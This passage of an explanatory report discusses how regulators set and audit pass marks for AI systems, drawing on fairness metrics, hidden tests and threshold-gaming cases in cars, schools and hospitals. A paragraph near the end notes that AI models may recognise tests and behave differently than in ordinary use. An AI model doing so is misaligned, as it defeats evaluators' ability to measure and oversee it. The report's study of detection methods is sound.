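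A regulator could set its pass mark on the consistency score, but it would need a longer test. For the best model, the margin of error was 1.5 points on the single-try score and 4.3 points on the consistency score, which depends on only 136 families.

### The system after the audit

A test score describes the system that took the test, and companies keep changing their systems. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, worked out how unfair a system could become after an audit if it had to keep only the decisions that the auditor had checked. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' selection rates. Whichever records the auditor checks, the largest possible increase in that difference is at least

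(*N* − *B*) / *s*<sub>max</sub>

where *B* is the number of records checked, *s*<sub>max</sub> is the size of the larger group, and *N* is the number of decisions that would widen the gap if the company reversed them.

Suppose a lender's system approves 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, and an auditor certifies the gap of 0.05. Approving any of the 500 rejected men would widen the gap, and so would rejecting any of the 450 approved women, so *N* is 950. If the auditor checked 300 records, the worst-case increase is at least

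(950 − 300) / 1,000 = 0.65

and the gap could grow from 0.05 to 0.70.

This calculation assumes the best case for the auditor, in which all 300 checked records were among the 950 that matter. A random 300 of the 2,000 records would include only about 142 of those 950 and leave a possible increase of about 0.81. To rule out any increase, the auditor would have to check all 950, nearly half of the records.

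The bound assumes an extreme case in which the company wants the largest gap it can get, which few companies would, and its model can change any unchecked decision without disturbing the checked ones. Real models are less flexible, since a change that affects one applicant usually affects similar applicants too. In experiments with logistic regression and small neural networks, Verma and colleagues found much smaller increases than the bound allows. For logistic regression on a dataset about criminal reoffending, checking more than about 50 records left very little room for change.

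The figure of 0.65 is the limit of what the certificate guarantees if the auditor knows nothing else about the company or its model, not a forecast of what a lender will do. Very large neural networks can memorize almost any set of decisions, so they probably come closer to the worst case than the models in the experiments did.

### Checks outside the company's control

An auditor is harder to deceive if it has information the company lacks. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor that holds its own set of examples with known correct answers and becomes suspicious when a system's answers stray too far from them. The paper proves that this gives no protection if the company knows what the auditor knows, so public datasets don't help. Private data help, but how much depends on the task. When the task was to recognize whether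 a person in a photograph was smiling, the unfairness a company could hide fell to zero as the auditor's sample grew toward 5,000. In the three other cases the paper examined, a company could still hide some unfairness even when the sample was large.

If an auditor sees a company's system only through a channel that the company runs, more queries through that channel cannot reveal whether users get the same treatment. The auditor needs a second source of data for comparison. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, cite the 2024 European elections, when researchers found discrepancies between TikTok's official data service and what the public saw. Such discrepancies may be accidental.

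The second source can be imperfect. In a simulated audit under the four-fifths rule, the second source used gender inferred from first names, with 94 percent accuracy. Cross-checking 127 of 750 queries gave the auditor a 70 percent chance of detecting a discrepancy just large enough to turn a fail into a pass. More cross-checks would raise that chance but leave fewer queries for measuring the impact ratio. The company also must not help decide how much disagreement between the sources counts as normal, or it could pass off a real discrepancy as noise.

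Held-out tests, whose items the developer has not seen, protect against training on the questions. Kelly and colleagues published 112 of their 544 questions and kept the other 432 private. Black and colleagues suggest that regulators test lending models on a hypothetical population that they keep secret from the lender. They also warn that developers have fit their models to hidden tests, and recommend that regulators refresh the data regularly or use several test sets. A developer that fails a hidden test has a harder time showing that a question was faulty. A held-out test of 300 questions is also as subject to luck as a public test of the same size.

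Monitoring after release covers the system's current version and the prompts people actually send, and it helps with models that can tell when they are being tested. It also produces much larger samples. If reviewers examine 10,000 random answers a month and find no failures, the rule of three supports a failure rate below 0.03 percent after one month and below 0.0025 percent after a year. This assumes that the system doesn't change during the year and that the reviewers can recognize a failure.

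The drawback of monitoring a system after release is that users encounter the failures first. That may be acceptable for a chatbot that sometimes miscounts coffee mugs, since the developer can correct the problem and most users lose little. For a harm that would be catastrophic even once, monitoring comes too late, and the regulator has to rely on evidence from before the release.

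## How threshold targeting is detected: cars, schools and hospitals

Results from many products, or from one product under several conditions, often show whether a developer improved its product or only found a way to pass, which a single passing score cannot show.

Threshold targeting means working to reach the pass mark rather than the goal the metric stands for. It can still bring real improvement, because making a better product is sometimes the easiest way to pass. To distinguish threshold targeting from pursuit of the goal, an investigator has to look at scores well away from the threshold, features the test leaves out, and everyday use. Improvements in these areas don't help a developer pass, but a developer pursuing the goal still has reason to make them.

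Four signs point to targeting: results cluster just on the passing side of the threshold, products improve only where someone tests them, effort shifts to the cases nearest the threshold, and products behave differently during the test. Older kinds of regulation provide well-measured examples of each.

### Cars just over the line

The US Gas Guzzler Tax on cars with poor fuel economy rises in steps. Since 1991, a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon has owed nothing, while a car rated at 22.4 has owed $1,000. A drop from 14.5 to 14.4 adds $900 to the tax. A tenth of a mile per gallon saves very little fuel, so without the tax a carmaker would have little reason to care which side of a step its car fell on.

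*Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) examined the ratings of 1,221 taxed models from 1991 to 2009. Of these, 150 had ratings ending in .5, which just qualified for a lower tax, and 99 had ratings ending in .4, which just missed it. If both endings were equally likely, 150 or more of the 249 ratings would end in .5 about seven times in 10,000. Economists call such an excess on the favorable side of a threshold bunching.

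But the two endings might not be equally likely even without a tax. If carmakers build more models at higher ratings, .5 will be a little more common than .4. Investigators therefore need a counterfactual, an estimate of how the ratings would have been spread if the step had not existed. They usually fit a smooth curve to the number of cars at each rating, leaving out the ratings near the step, and compare the actual count near the step with the curve.

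The curve predicted that 57 percent of the cars within one mile per gallon of the 22.5 line would be above it, but 82 percent were. If the extra cars would otherwise have fallen just short, carmakers lifted over the line 25 of every 43 cars that would have narrowly missed it.

A smooth curve could still be a misleading comparison if cars tended to cluster at 22.5 for engineering reasons. Sallee and Slemrod checked this by looking at vehicles whose makers had no tax to avoid. They found no bunching at values ending in .5 among light trucks in the same range of fuel economy or among cars too efficient to owe the tax.

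Canada provided another check in March 2007, when it introduced taxes and rebates with their own steps, apparently surprising carmakers. Carmakers were already producing their 2007 models but still had time to adjust the 2008 models. Among models that were close to a better bracket in 2007 and whose fuel economy then changed, 26 landed just inside the better bracket and 3 just short of it.

Carmakers can make such small adjustments late, with low-friction lubricants, lighter parts or a panel that smooths the airflow under the car. They can't keep repeating the test and report only the best result, because US rules require them to report all valid tests and average them. The adjusted cars therefore do use slightly less fuel, and the bunching is evidence that engineers worked to meet the threshold, not that anyone cheated. But Sallee and Slemrod calculated that these last adjustments did society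 more harm than good.

### Adding weight to meet a fuel standard

In Japan, targeting worked directly against the goal of saving fuel. The country's fuel-economy standard loosens in steps as cars get heavier. Under the standard that applied until 2008, the target was 13 kilometers per liter for a car just under 1,520 kilograms, but only 10.5 for a car at 1,520 kilograms. A carmaker could bring a car closer to compliance by making it heavier.

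Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, measured how often this happened. They sorted cars into bins 10 kilograms wide and fitted the equation

*c*<sub>*j*</sub> = *P*(*w*<sub>*j*</sub>) + *B*<sub>*j*</sub> + *ε*<sub>*j*</sub>

where *c*<sub>*j*</sub> is the number of cars in bin *j*, *P* is a smooth curve that depends on the weight *w*<sub>*j*</sub>, and *ε*<sub>*j*</sub> is leftover noise. The term *B*<sub>*j*</sub> is zero except in the bins where a step begins. There it absorbs the whole difference between the real count and the curve, so the spikes don't pull the curve upward.

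This first estimate needs a correction because the extra cars at a step came from lighter bins. Those bins now hold fewer cars than they would have without the rule, so a curve fitted to them is too low. Ito and Sallee put the displaced cars back into the lighter bins and refitted the curve, repeating this until the estimate stopped changing. At 1,520 kilograms, the final curve predicts about 104 cars, but there were about 389, an excess of 285.

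In 2009 the government introduced a new standard with steps at different weights, and the spikes moved to the new steps. That move is hard to explain by engineering. About 10 percent of models gained weight because of the rules, and under the older standard the affected cars gained about 110 kilograms on average.

Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to pedestrians and to people in other cars. In a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Ito and Sallee estimate that the added danger costs roughly $1 billion a year. Bunching looks much the same in the US and Japanese data, even though the American adjustments saved a little fuel and the Japanese ones wasted it, so an investigator who finds a spike still has to find out how the products reached the threshold.

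### The side nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US nonprofit that crash-tests cars and publishes ratings, introduced a "small overlap" test in 2012. Only the outer quarter of the car's front hits a barrier at 40 miles an hour, as it might hit a tree or a pole. The institute tested the driver's side because every car has a driver but not always a passenger. In response, manufacturers changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating.

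In 2016 the institute crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), only one would have earned a good rating on the passenger's side, while three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal and one poor. In the 2015 Toyota RAV4, which did worst, the barrier pushed up to 13 inches farther into the passenger's side than into the driver's, and the door came open.

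Some of the difference may be innocent. The parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's footwell, and two crashes of the same model never turn out exactly alike. IIHS thought that normal variation could explain the small gaps in two of the SUVs. But when its engineers ran an older test on the RAV4's passenger side, in which 40 percent of the car's front hits the barrier, the car did about as well as on the driver's side. Countries that drive on the left run that older test with the driver on the right, so a carmaker selling worldwide has to protect both sides. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, normally on the driver's side alone, and in that test the RAV4 was weaker on the passenger's side.

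The finding is less damning because the institute had encouraged manufacturers to start with the driver's side if that let them fix more vehicles quickly. Drivers did get better protection, and testing both sides from the start might have delayed it. But a buyer who assumed a good rating applied to the whole car would have been wrong about the passenger seat.

IIHS began rating passenger-side protection in 2017. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reported that no car in the first round of midsize tests had a poor or marginal structure, and that the most urgent remaining problem was protecting passengers' heads with better airbags and belts. In a later round, five of seven small SUVs earned a good rating, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. The seven models tested in 2016 were a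 different set, so comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of the improvement. The results still suggest that manufacturers had known how to protect the passenger but needed a reason to do it.

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected an official emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

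### Pupils near the pass mark

No Child Left Behind, a US education law, judged schools by the share of their pupils who reached a "proficient" score. A school could improve its result by raising a pupil's score two points to reach that level, but not by raising a pupil's score 30 points if she still fell short.

In a 2010 paper, the economists Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach studied the effect on fifth graders in Chicago. They compared pupils who took the state test in 2002, when the law had just attached consequences to it, with pupils of similar earlier achievement who had taken it the year before. Reading and math scores rose for pupils in the middle of the range. The lowest-achieving pupils did not score higher, and the evidence for the highest-achieving pupils was mixed. The economists found a similar pattern after Chicago introduced its own accountability rules in 1996.

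The city's average score alone would have shown only an improvement. The pattern appears only when researchers compare pupils by their starting scores, so they need an earlier score for each child. It is consistent with teachers giving their time to pupils who might reach the pass mark, but middling pupils may also be the easiest to help under any program. Moving the pass mark would separate these explanations, as moving the steps did in Japan, because gains caused by the mark would move with it.

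### England's four-hour target

From 2004, hospitals in England had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 percent of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the figure to 95 percent in 2010. Managers who kept missing the target could lose their jobs. By 2011, a hospital that missed it in any week was fined about $300 for each patient who stayed longer than four hours, more than twice what it earned from an average patient.

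Reported waits fell quickly. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found that 23 percent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments in 2002, compared with 5.3 percent in the spring of 2004.

Some of that success existed only in the official figures, and some was achieved in ways that harmed other patients. The figures for 2004–05 showed 96 percent of patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 percent of patients surveyed said they had. Doctors told the British Medical Association that hospitals brought in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could treat them in time.

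The target also seems to have saved lives. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, found a very large spike in departures at four hours and used it much as Ito and Sallee used the spikes in car weight. They estimated how long patients would have stayed without the target, then compared their outcomes. Patients affected by the target spent 21 minutes less in the department on average, and those who left within four hours only because of the target spent 59 minutes less.

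Doctors ordered more tests for the affected patients and admitted more of them. Many of the extra admissions seem to have been made to end the measured wait, since these patients received hardly any further treatment. Government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5 percent. Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14 percent among the affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3 percent, partly because more people in any group of patients die as time passes.

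The estimate could be wrong if hospitals hurried healthier patients through, because those patients would have been less likely to die anyway. Gruber and colleagues found little meaningful difference between the hurried patients and the others in the characteristics they could observe. They had no records of waiting times from before the target, so they could not compare the same hospitals with and without it.

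They also examined whether shorter waits or extra admissions had prevented the deaths. Deaths fell more in groups of patients whose waits had fallen more, but not where hospitals had admitted more extra patients. In their VoxEU summary, the researchers say this comparison is not causal but points strongly to shorter waits. A later study of more than 5 million patients in England fits that reading. It found one extra death for every 82 patients admitted six to eight hours after arrival, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED ...*.

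The four-hour target probably worked so well because waiting harms sick people. A manager who hurries a patient through only to protect the hospital's figures still shortens the wait, whereas adding weight to a car doesn't improve its fuel economy. But the 14 percent figure covers only emergency department patients, so it leaves out anyone whose operation a hospital canceled to free up staff.

### The data an AI investigator would need

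An investigator looking for bunching needs exact scores from many systems, including those that failed. Tax records alone would have omitted the largest pile-up in the US car data, because they list only cars that owe the tax and a car at 22.5 owes nothing. Sallee and Slemrod had to reconstruct the missing ratings from the environmental regulator's test results. A public register of AI systems that passed would have the opposite gap, with no scores below the line for comparison. Scores from before the rule took effect would also help.

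Targeting is also harder to detect when there are few systems. With 249 cars near a step, a 60–40 split was almost certainly not due to chance. With 25 chatbots, a split of 15 to 10 or more in favor of the passing side would happen by chance about 21 percent of the time. There may be enough hiring tools for such a test, and New York City's published audits contain impact ratios for some of them. An AI developer also has less control over its score than a carmaker has over a car's weight, because the score depends partly on luck. Developers who aim a little above the mark to be safe would produce a broad hump of scores there, so the lack of a sharp spike would not rule out targeting.

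To detect improvement limited to what a test measures, an investigator needs comparable results that the rule does not cover. These could be results on the same questions in another language or, for Meta's legal settlement on housing advertisements, results for the company's other advertisements. Humanity's Last Exam allows a similar comparison because it has both published and private questions. If new models improved much faster on the published questions, their developers probably trained on them, deliberately or not. The investigator also needs to know how large the gap was before the rule. A chatbot may be worse in Welsh than in English simply because it had less Welsh training data.

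Evaluators can detect a shift of effort toward cases near the pass mark only by comparing versions of the system from before and after the rule, with separate results for each group or type of question. Suppose a rule requires a chatbot to reach 90 percent in 15 of 20 languages. A developer with 12 languages above the mark could pass by working on three that score 88 and neglecting those that score 50. The average over all 20 languages would rise slightly whether the developer worked on those three or on the weaker ones, but the scores for each language would show which it chose.

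To detect behavior that changes under test, the investigator needs to run the same prompts twice, once in the official test and once through ordinary accounts that the company can't link to an auditor. With 1,000 prompts, a drop in the refusal rate from 95 percent in the test to 94 percent outside it could easily be luck, but a drop to 80 percent could not. A large gap could come from a deliberate switch like Volkswagen's, from different instructions or filters in the public product, or from evaluation awareness, the model's ability to tell that it is being tested. To separate these causes, the investigator would need the company's records of which model, instructions and filters produced each answer.

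## Choosing the fairness metric

A rule that requires an AI system to be fair needs a metric before it can have a pass mark. The common fairness metrics often give conflicting results for the same system, which can score perfectly on one and fail another badly. Whether the system passes then depends on which metric is chosen, and moving the threshold a few points makes little difference.

### Three metrics for one risk tool

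A hypothetical tool predicts whether defendants will commit another crime if a court releases them, and labels each one high or low risk. It assesses two groups of 100 defendants each. In group A, 50 will reoffend, and in group B, 20 will, so the groups' base rates (the shares who will reoffend) are 50 and 20 percent.

Demographic parity, or equal selection rates, here means that the tool labels the same share of each group low risk, which is the favorable label. Equal error rates mean that the tool is wrong equally often in both groups, both about people who will reoffend and about people who won't. Calibration means that people with the same label, high risk or low risk, reoffend at the same rate whichever group they belong to.

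Suppose that in each group the tool labels as high-risk 80 percent of the people who will reoffend and 20 percent of those who won't.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders labeled high risk | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Others labeled high risk | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Share of high-risk people who reoffend | 80% | 50% |
| Share of the group labeled low risk | 50% | 68% |

The two groups have identical error rates, so the tool would meet any pass mark for equal error rates. It is far from calibrated: a high-risk label is right 80 percent of the time in group A and 50 percent of the time in group B. Its impact ratio is 0.50 ÷ 0.68 = 0.74, which is below four-fifths.

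The developer could make the high-risk label equally reliable for both groups by reducing the number of harmless people in group B who get it from 16 to 4. But then 5 percent of harmless people in group B and 20 percent in group A would get the label, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.63.

No amount of engineering short of perfect prediction removes this conflict. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *t* the share of its reoffenders whom the tool labels high risk, and *f* the share of the others whom it labels high risk. Among high-risk people in that group, the ratio of reoffenders to others is

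(*t* / *f*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

With equal error rates, *t*/*f* is the same for both groups. But *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so the ratio of true to false positives is four times as high in group A. The label therefore can't mean the same thing in both groups.

A tool that catches any reoffenders can avoid this difference between the groups only if *f* = 0, which means every high-risk label is correct. But among people labeled low-risk, the ratio of reoffenders to others is then (1 − *t*) × *p*/(1 − *p*), which is again four times as high in group A unless *t* = 1, in which case the tool never makes a mistake.

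Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved the general result, for scores with any number of levels, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They also showed that a tool can come close to meeting both conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or its predictions are nearly perfect.

### The COMPAS dispute

Their proof followed a public argument over COMPAS, a risk score that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who reoffended, it had rated 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants as low risk.

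Northpointe replied that the score predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. ProPublica's own data support this, since 63 percent of the Black defendants with a medium or high rating reoffended, as did 59 percent of the white ones.

Both sides had their numbers right. In the data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so an imperfect score had to do badly on at least one side's metric. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), derived a formula that shows how badly. If *v* is the share of high-risk people who reoffend, then

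*f* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × *t*

Suppose Northpointe had made COMPAS equally reliable for both groups, with *v* at 60 percent, and equally good at catching reoffenders, with *t* at 65 percent. The formula still gives a false-alarm rate of 45 percent for Black defendants and 28 percent for white ones, so most of the gap that ProPublica found would have remained.

COMPAS would have failed a rule that capped the gap in false-alarm rates at five points, but passed one that capped the gap in *v* at five points. A defendant who is not going to reoffend has good reason to care about false alarms, while a judge who reads the rating needs it to mean the same thing for everyone. All these figures count a person as reoffending only if the police found out. If the police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are distorted, and neither metric would show it.

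### A face-matching threshold in Britain

British police faced a similar choice with software that searches about 19 million custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown suspect, and the software returns the photographs whose similarity to it exceeds a face-match threshold. This threshold is a setting in the software, not a pass mark the software has to reach. Raising or lowering it changes which groups the errors affect.

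The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the software on a database of about 180,000 photographs. The laboratory ran 3,513 searches for people in the database, to measure how often the software found them, and 3,914 for people who were not, to measure how often it produced a false match.

| Face-match threshold | Found, Black people | Found, white people | False match, Black people | False match, white people |
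|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 51.0% | 11.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.2% | 98.7% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.85 | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a setting of 0.90, the software made no false matches for anyone, but it found a smaller share of the Black people it should have found than of the white people. It found 97.9 percent of the Asian people. Someone who measured fairness by false matches would choose 0.90, and someone who measured it by successful searches would choose 0.85 or lower.

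Even for false matches alone, it matters whether the metric is the difference or the ratio between two groups' rates. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.80 cuts the difference between the rates for Black and white people from 39 percentage points to about 5, but increases the ratio from about 4 to more than 100. The exact ratio at 0.80 means little, because the white rate is so low that it probably reflects a single false match. Still, a pass mark based on ratios would have penalized a change that made false matches much rarer for both groups.

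Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the technology was biased. The National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The next month it reversed the order, after police forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads". According to council documents that the reporters saw, the share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 percent. In the documents, the council acknowledges that the change reduced bias by race, age and gender, but describes "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness".

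Potential matches include false ones, so that large fall doesn't show how many useful leads the police lost. In the laboratory's test, going from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7 percent of correct matches. The laboratory mostly used clear photographs, though, and stills from security cameras would probably score lower, so the police may have lost considerably more.

The Home Office, which is the ministry responsible for policing, and the council both refused to tell the reporters which threshold the police now use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test states that at the operational setting, searches for a person who is in the database succeed more than 99 percent of the time. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where it produces far more false matches for Black people than for white people.

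The Home Office relies on trained staff to check every match. A police inspectorate's report of November 2026 makes that safeguard look weaker. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, not evidence, and the software still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often. Council documents from a year earlier recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned because of a false match.

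The Home Office received the first findings in March 2024, according to a minister's parliamentary answer, *Police* (Home Office, 2026). The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

Better software may end the trade-off. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* describes tests of an Idemia algorithm that the Home Office intends to use in a new national service. Over a range of settings, the algorithm found everyone it should have found and made no false matches in any group. A tool that makes no mistakes is the exception in the proof, because it can satisfy equal error rates and calibration together. The algorithm may not do as well on a blurred frame from a shop camera.

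### The four-fifths rule as the agencies wrote it

The best-known fairness number in American employment law, the 80 percent test, compares selection rates and does not account for errors. California's fair employment commission published the test in 1972, and four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978.

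Under the Guidelines, a gap too small to break the rule can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers. The agencies called the figure a rule of thumb to keep their attention on serious discrepancies, not a legal definition.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out a three-step legal test. The office gives the executive branch legal advice, and Title VII is the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even if that defense succeeds, the employer can still lose by refusing to adopt an equally effective practice with less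 impact. Under this test, a hiring tool with a ratio of 0.7 can be lawful and one with 0.85 unlawful.

The exceptions exist because the ratio ignores sample size. Suppose 10 men and 10 women apply for eight places, and 5 men and 3 women get them. The ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.60, well below the threshold. But if the employer had chosen the eight at random, a split at least this uneven would have come up about 65 percent of the time.

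Now suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, and the employer advances 5,000 men and 4,500 women. The ratio is 0.90, which looks comfortable. The standard significance test divides the gap in selection rates by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

0.05 / √(0.475 × 0.525 × 2 / 10,000) ≈ 7.1

The Supreme Court suggested in 1977 that gaps of more than two or three standard deviations are suspicious. Chance would produce a gap of seven standard deviations less than once in 100 billion tries. If women had advanced at the men's rate, 500 more of them would have advanced.

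Statistical significance alone is no better as a pass mark. If an employer's tool screens 100,000 applicants of each sex and selects 50 percent of one and 49.5 percent of the other, the gap is 2.2 standard deviations and the ratio of the selection rates is 0.99. Few people would call that tool unfair, but it would fail a rule that required the gap to be insignificant. Such a rule would also favor employers with few applicants, whose gaps are hard to distinguish from chance.

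### From a rule of thumb to a design target

Software developers dropped most of these qualifications. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, argue that researchers turned one part of discrimination law into a "disparate impact metric" and then built it into popular fairness toolkits. They call this "epistemic trespassing" because it uses an abstraction in settings where it may not apply. A developer who gets 0.81 from such a toolkit could easily conclude that a product is legal, even if it is a medical or lending product that the Guidelines never covered.

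In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (2024), the computer scientist Manish Raghavan and the law professor Pauline Kim also warn that using the ratio while building a tool invites gaming. The federal agencies used it to review decisions an employer had already made, whereas a developer can keep changing the tool until the ratio is high enough. Raghavan and Kim add that a developer has information an enforcement agency usually lacks, such as how accurate the tool is for each group, and would do better to use that information than to rely on selection rates alone.

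Hiring vendors were already using the ratio this way. In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Raghavan and three colleagues examined the public statements of 18 companies that sell automated assessments of job applicants. Some described building a model, checking its selection rates and, if a group's rate was low, removing the inputs responsible and retraining it. American law pushes vendors toward this method because it has barred them since 1991 from using a different cutoff score for each race.

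Christo Wilson and colleagues audited one such vendor, pymetrics, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021). The company had applicants play short computer games and compared their play with that of an employer's successful staff. It tested candidate models on people whose sex and ethnicity it knew, and released a model only if it met the four-fifths rule. The auditors confirmed that the software did this. Pymetrics paid for the audit and some of its employees were coauthors, but the outside researchers had access to the source code.

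Pymetrics treated 0.8 as a constraint and maximized predictive accuracy within it. This at least keeps a badly skewed model from reaching an employer. It guarantees less about the employer's own applicants, who may differ from the people in pymetrics's test data, as rural borrowers differed from urban ones in Black and colleagues' mortgage experiment.

### Upstart and the price of a fairer model

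A numerical threshold can instead prompt a search for something better. Upstart, an online lending platform, tried this after the Student Borrower Protection Center, a consumer group, raised concerns that Upstart's use of education data disadvantaged graduates of historically Black colleges. In December 2020, Upstart, the consumer group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed a civil rights law firm to test the company's AI model.

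Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), found no evidence that individual inputs were standing in for race, but found that the model approved Black applicants at a lower rate. It recommended that Upstart look for an alternative model with a smaller gap whenever a group's impact ratio was below 0.90 and the gap was statistically significant. Upstart agreed, but because of operating costs, it planned to use its newest method of reducing gaps only when the ratio was below 0.80 and to keep a more traditional search for most cases between 0.80 and 0.90.

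The two sides could not agree on how much accuracy a fairer model could acceptably lose. Suppose Upstart's model scores 80 on an accuracy measure, with a likely range of 79 to 81, and a fairer model scores 79.6. Relman Colfax would call the fairer model acceptable because 79.6 is within the range. Upstart wanted to measure the difference between the two models directly. Both can be tested on the same loans, so much of the uncertainty cancels out, and the loss of 0.4 could be real.

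Upstart's method is the better way to find out which model is more accurate, but Relman Colfax argued that a difference in accuracy can be real and still too small to matter to a business. The firm also pointed out that a lender tunes its existing model to maximize its score on the chosen accuracy measure, so a fairer alternative will usually score a little lower. If alternatives have to match the existing score exactly, lenders may rarely, if ever, adopt one, however carefully they search.

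Upstart answered that it depends on money from lenders and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy. Relman Colfax found in its own tests that a fairer model was almost indistinguishable from the existing one at predicting default alone, but that adopting it could affect the lenders and investors, and therefore Upstart. Relman Colfax's range is also an awkward measure of what matters to a business. If the range comes from limited test data, more data would narrow it, and Upstart would have to give up less accuracy for no commercial reason.

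The monitorship ended in March 2024 with this disagreement unresolved. Upstart kept the 0.90 trigger and declined the accuracy rule. Relman Colfax did not validate the company's new method but conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

### Colorado's two-part trigger

Colorado's insurance regulator proposed a test that combined statistical significance with the size of the gap. It published the draft rule for life insurers in September 2023 under a 2021 law against unfair discrimination, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulation on AI Testing for Life Insurers* (2023). Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates. They would have to test further only if the difference was statistically significant and at least five percentage points (Locke Lord, 2023).

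This handles both hiring examples sensibly. The employer with 20,000 applicants would have to continue past the first step, because its gap is exactly five points, while the employer with 20 would stop there. But a small insurer could pass despite a large gap. If it approved 80 of 100 white applicants and 70 of 100 Black applicants, the ten-point difference would not be statistically significant by the usual standard.

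Measuring the gap in percentage points instead of as a ratio also changes who has to act. With approval rates of 60 and 54 percent, a large insurer would trigger further testing in Colorado but pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.90. With rates of 12 and 8 percent, it would avoid further testing but fail the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.67.

The trigger never took effect. After life insurers asked what to put in their annual reports, the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Revised Bulletin No. B-10.004* explained that the regulator had not adopted testing rules. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* describes a later version, which excuses life, car and health insurers from describing such tests until the regulator adopts rules for them. Colorado extended its general rules on governing algorithms to car and health insurers in 2025, LexBlog reported. Insurers there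 therefore have to document how they manage the risk of discrimination, but they don't have to meet a numerical pass mark.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results regardless of an employer's likely intent. Much of its reasoning concerns threshold targeting. The office argues that employers who fear liability will make decisions by race to improve their numbers. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that this was illegal.

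Under the Guidelines, an employer with a low ratio could leave it unchanged if a validation study showed that its test predicted job performance. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for one common type of study and argues that such burdens push employers toward race-based decisions. A cost-minimizing employer might plausibly respond that way. Cheaper validation would also weaken the incentive, but the opinion goes much further and presumes that selection procedures are related to the job. Only irrational or arbitrary procedures could then create liability, so an employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.5 would seldom have to justify it.

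According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, former leaders of federal equal-employment agencies object that the opinion relies on a solo concurrence by Justice Antonin Scalia in the New Haven case and ignores how the majority reconciled the two parts of the statute.

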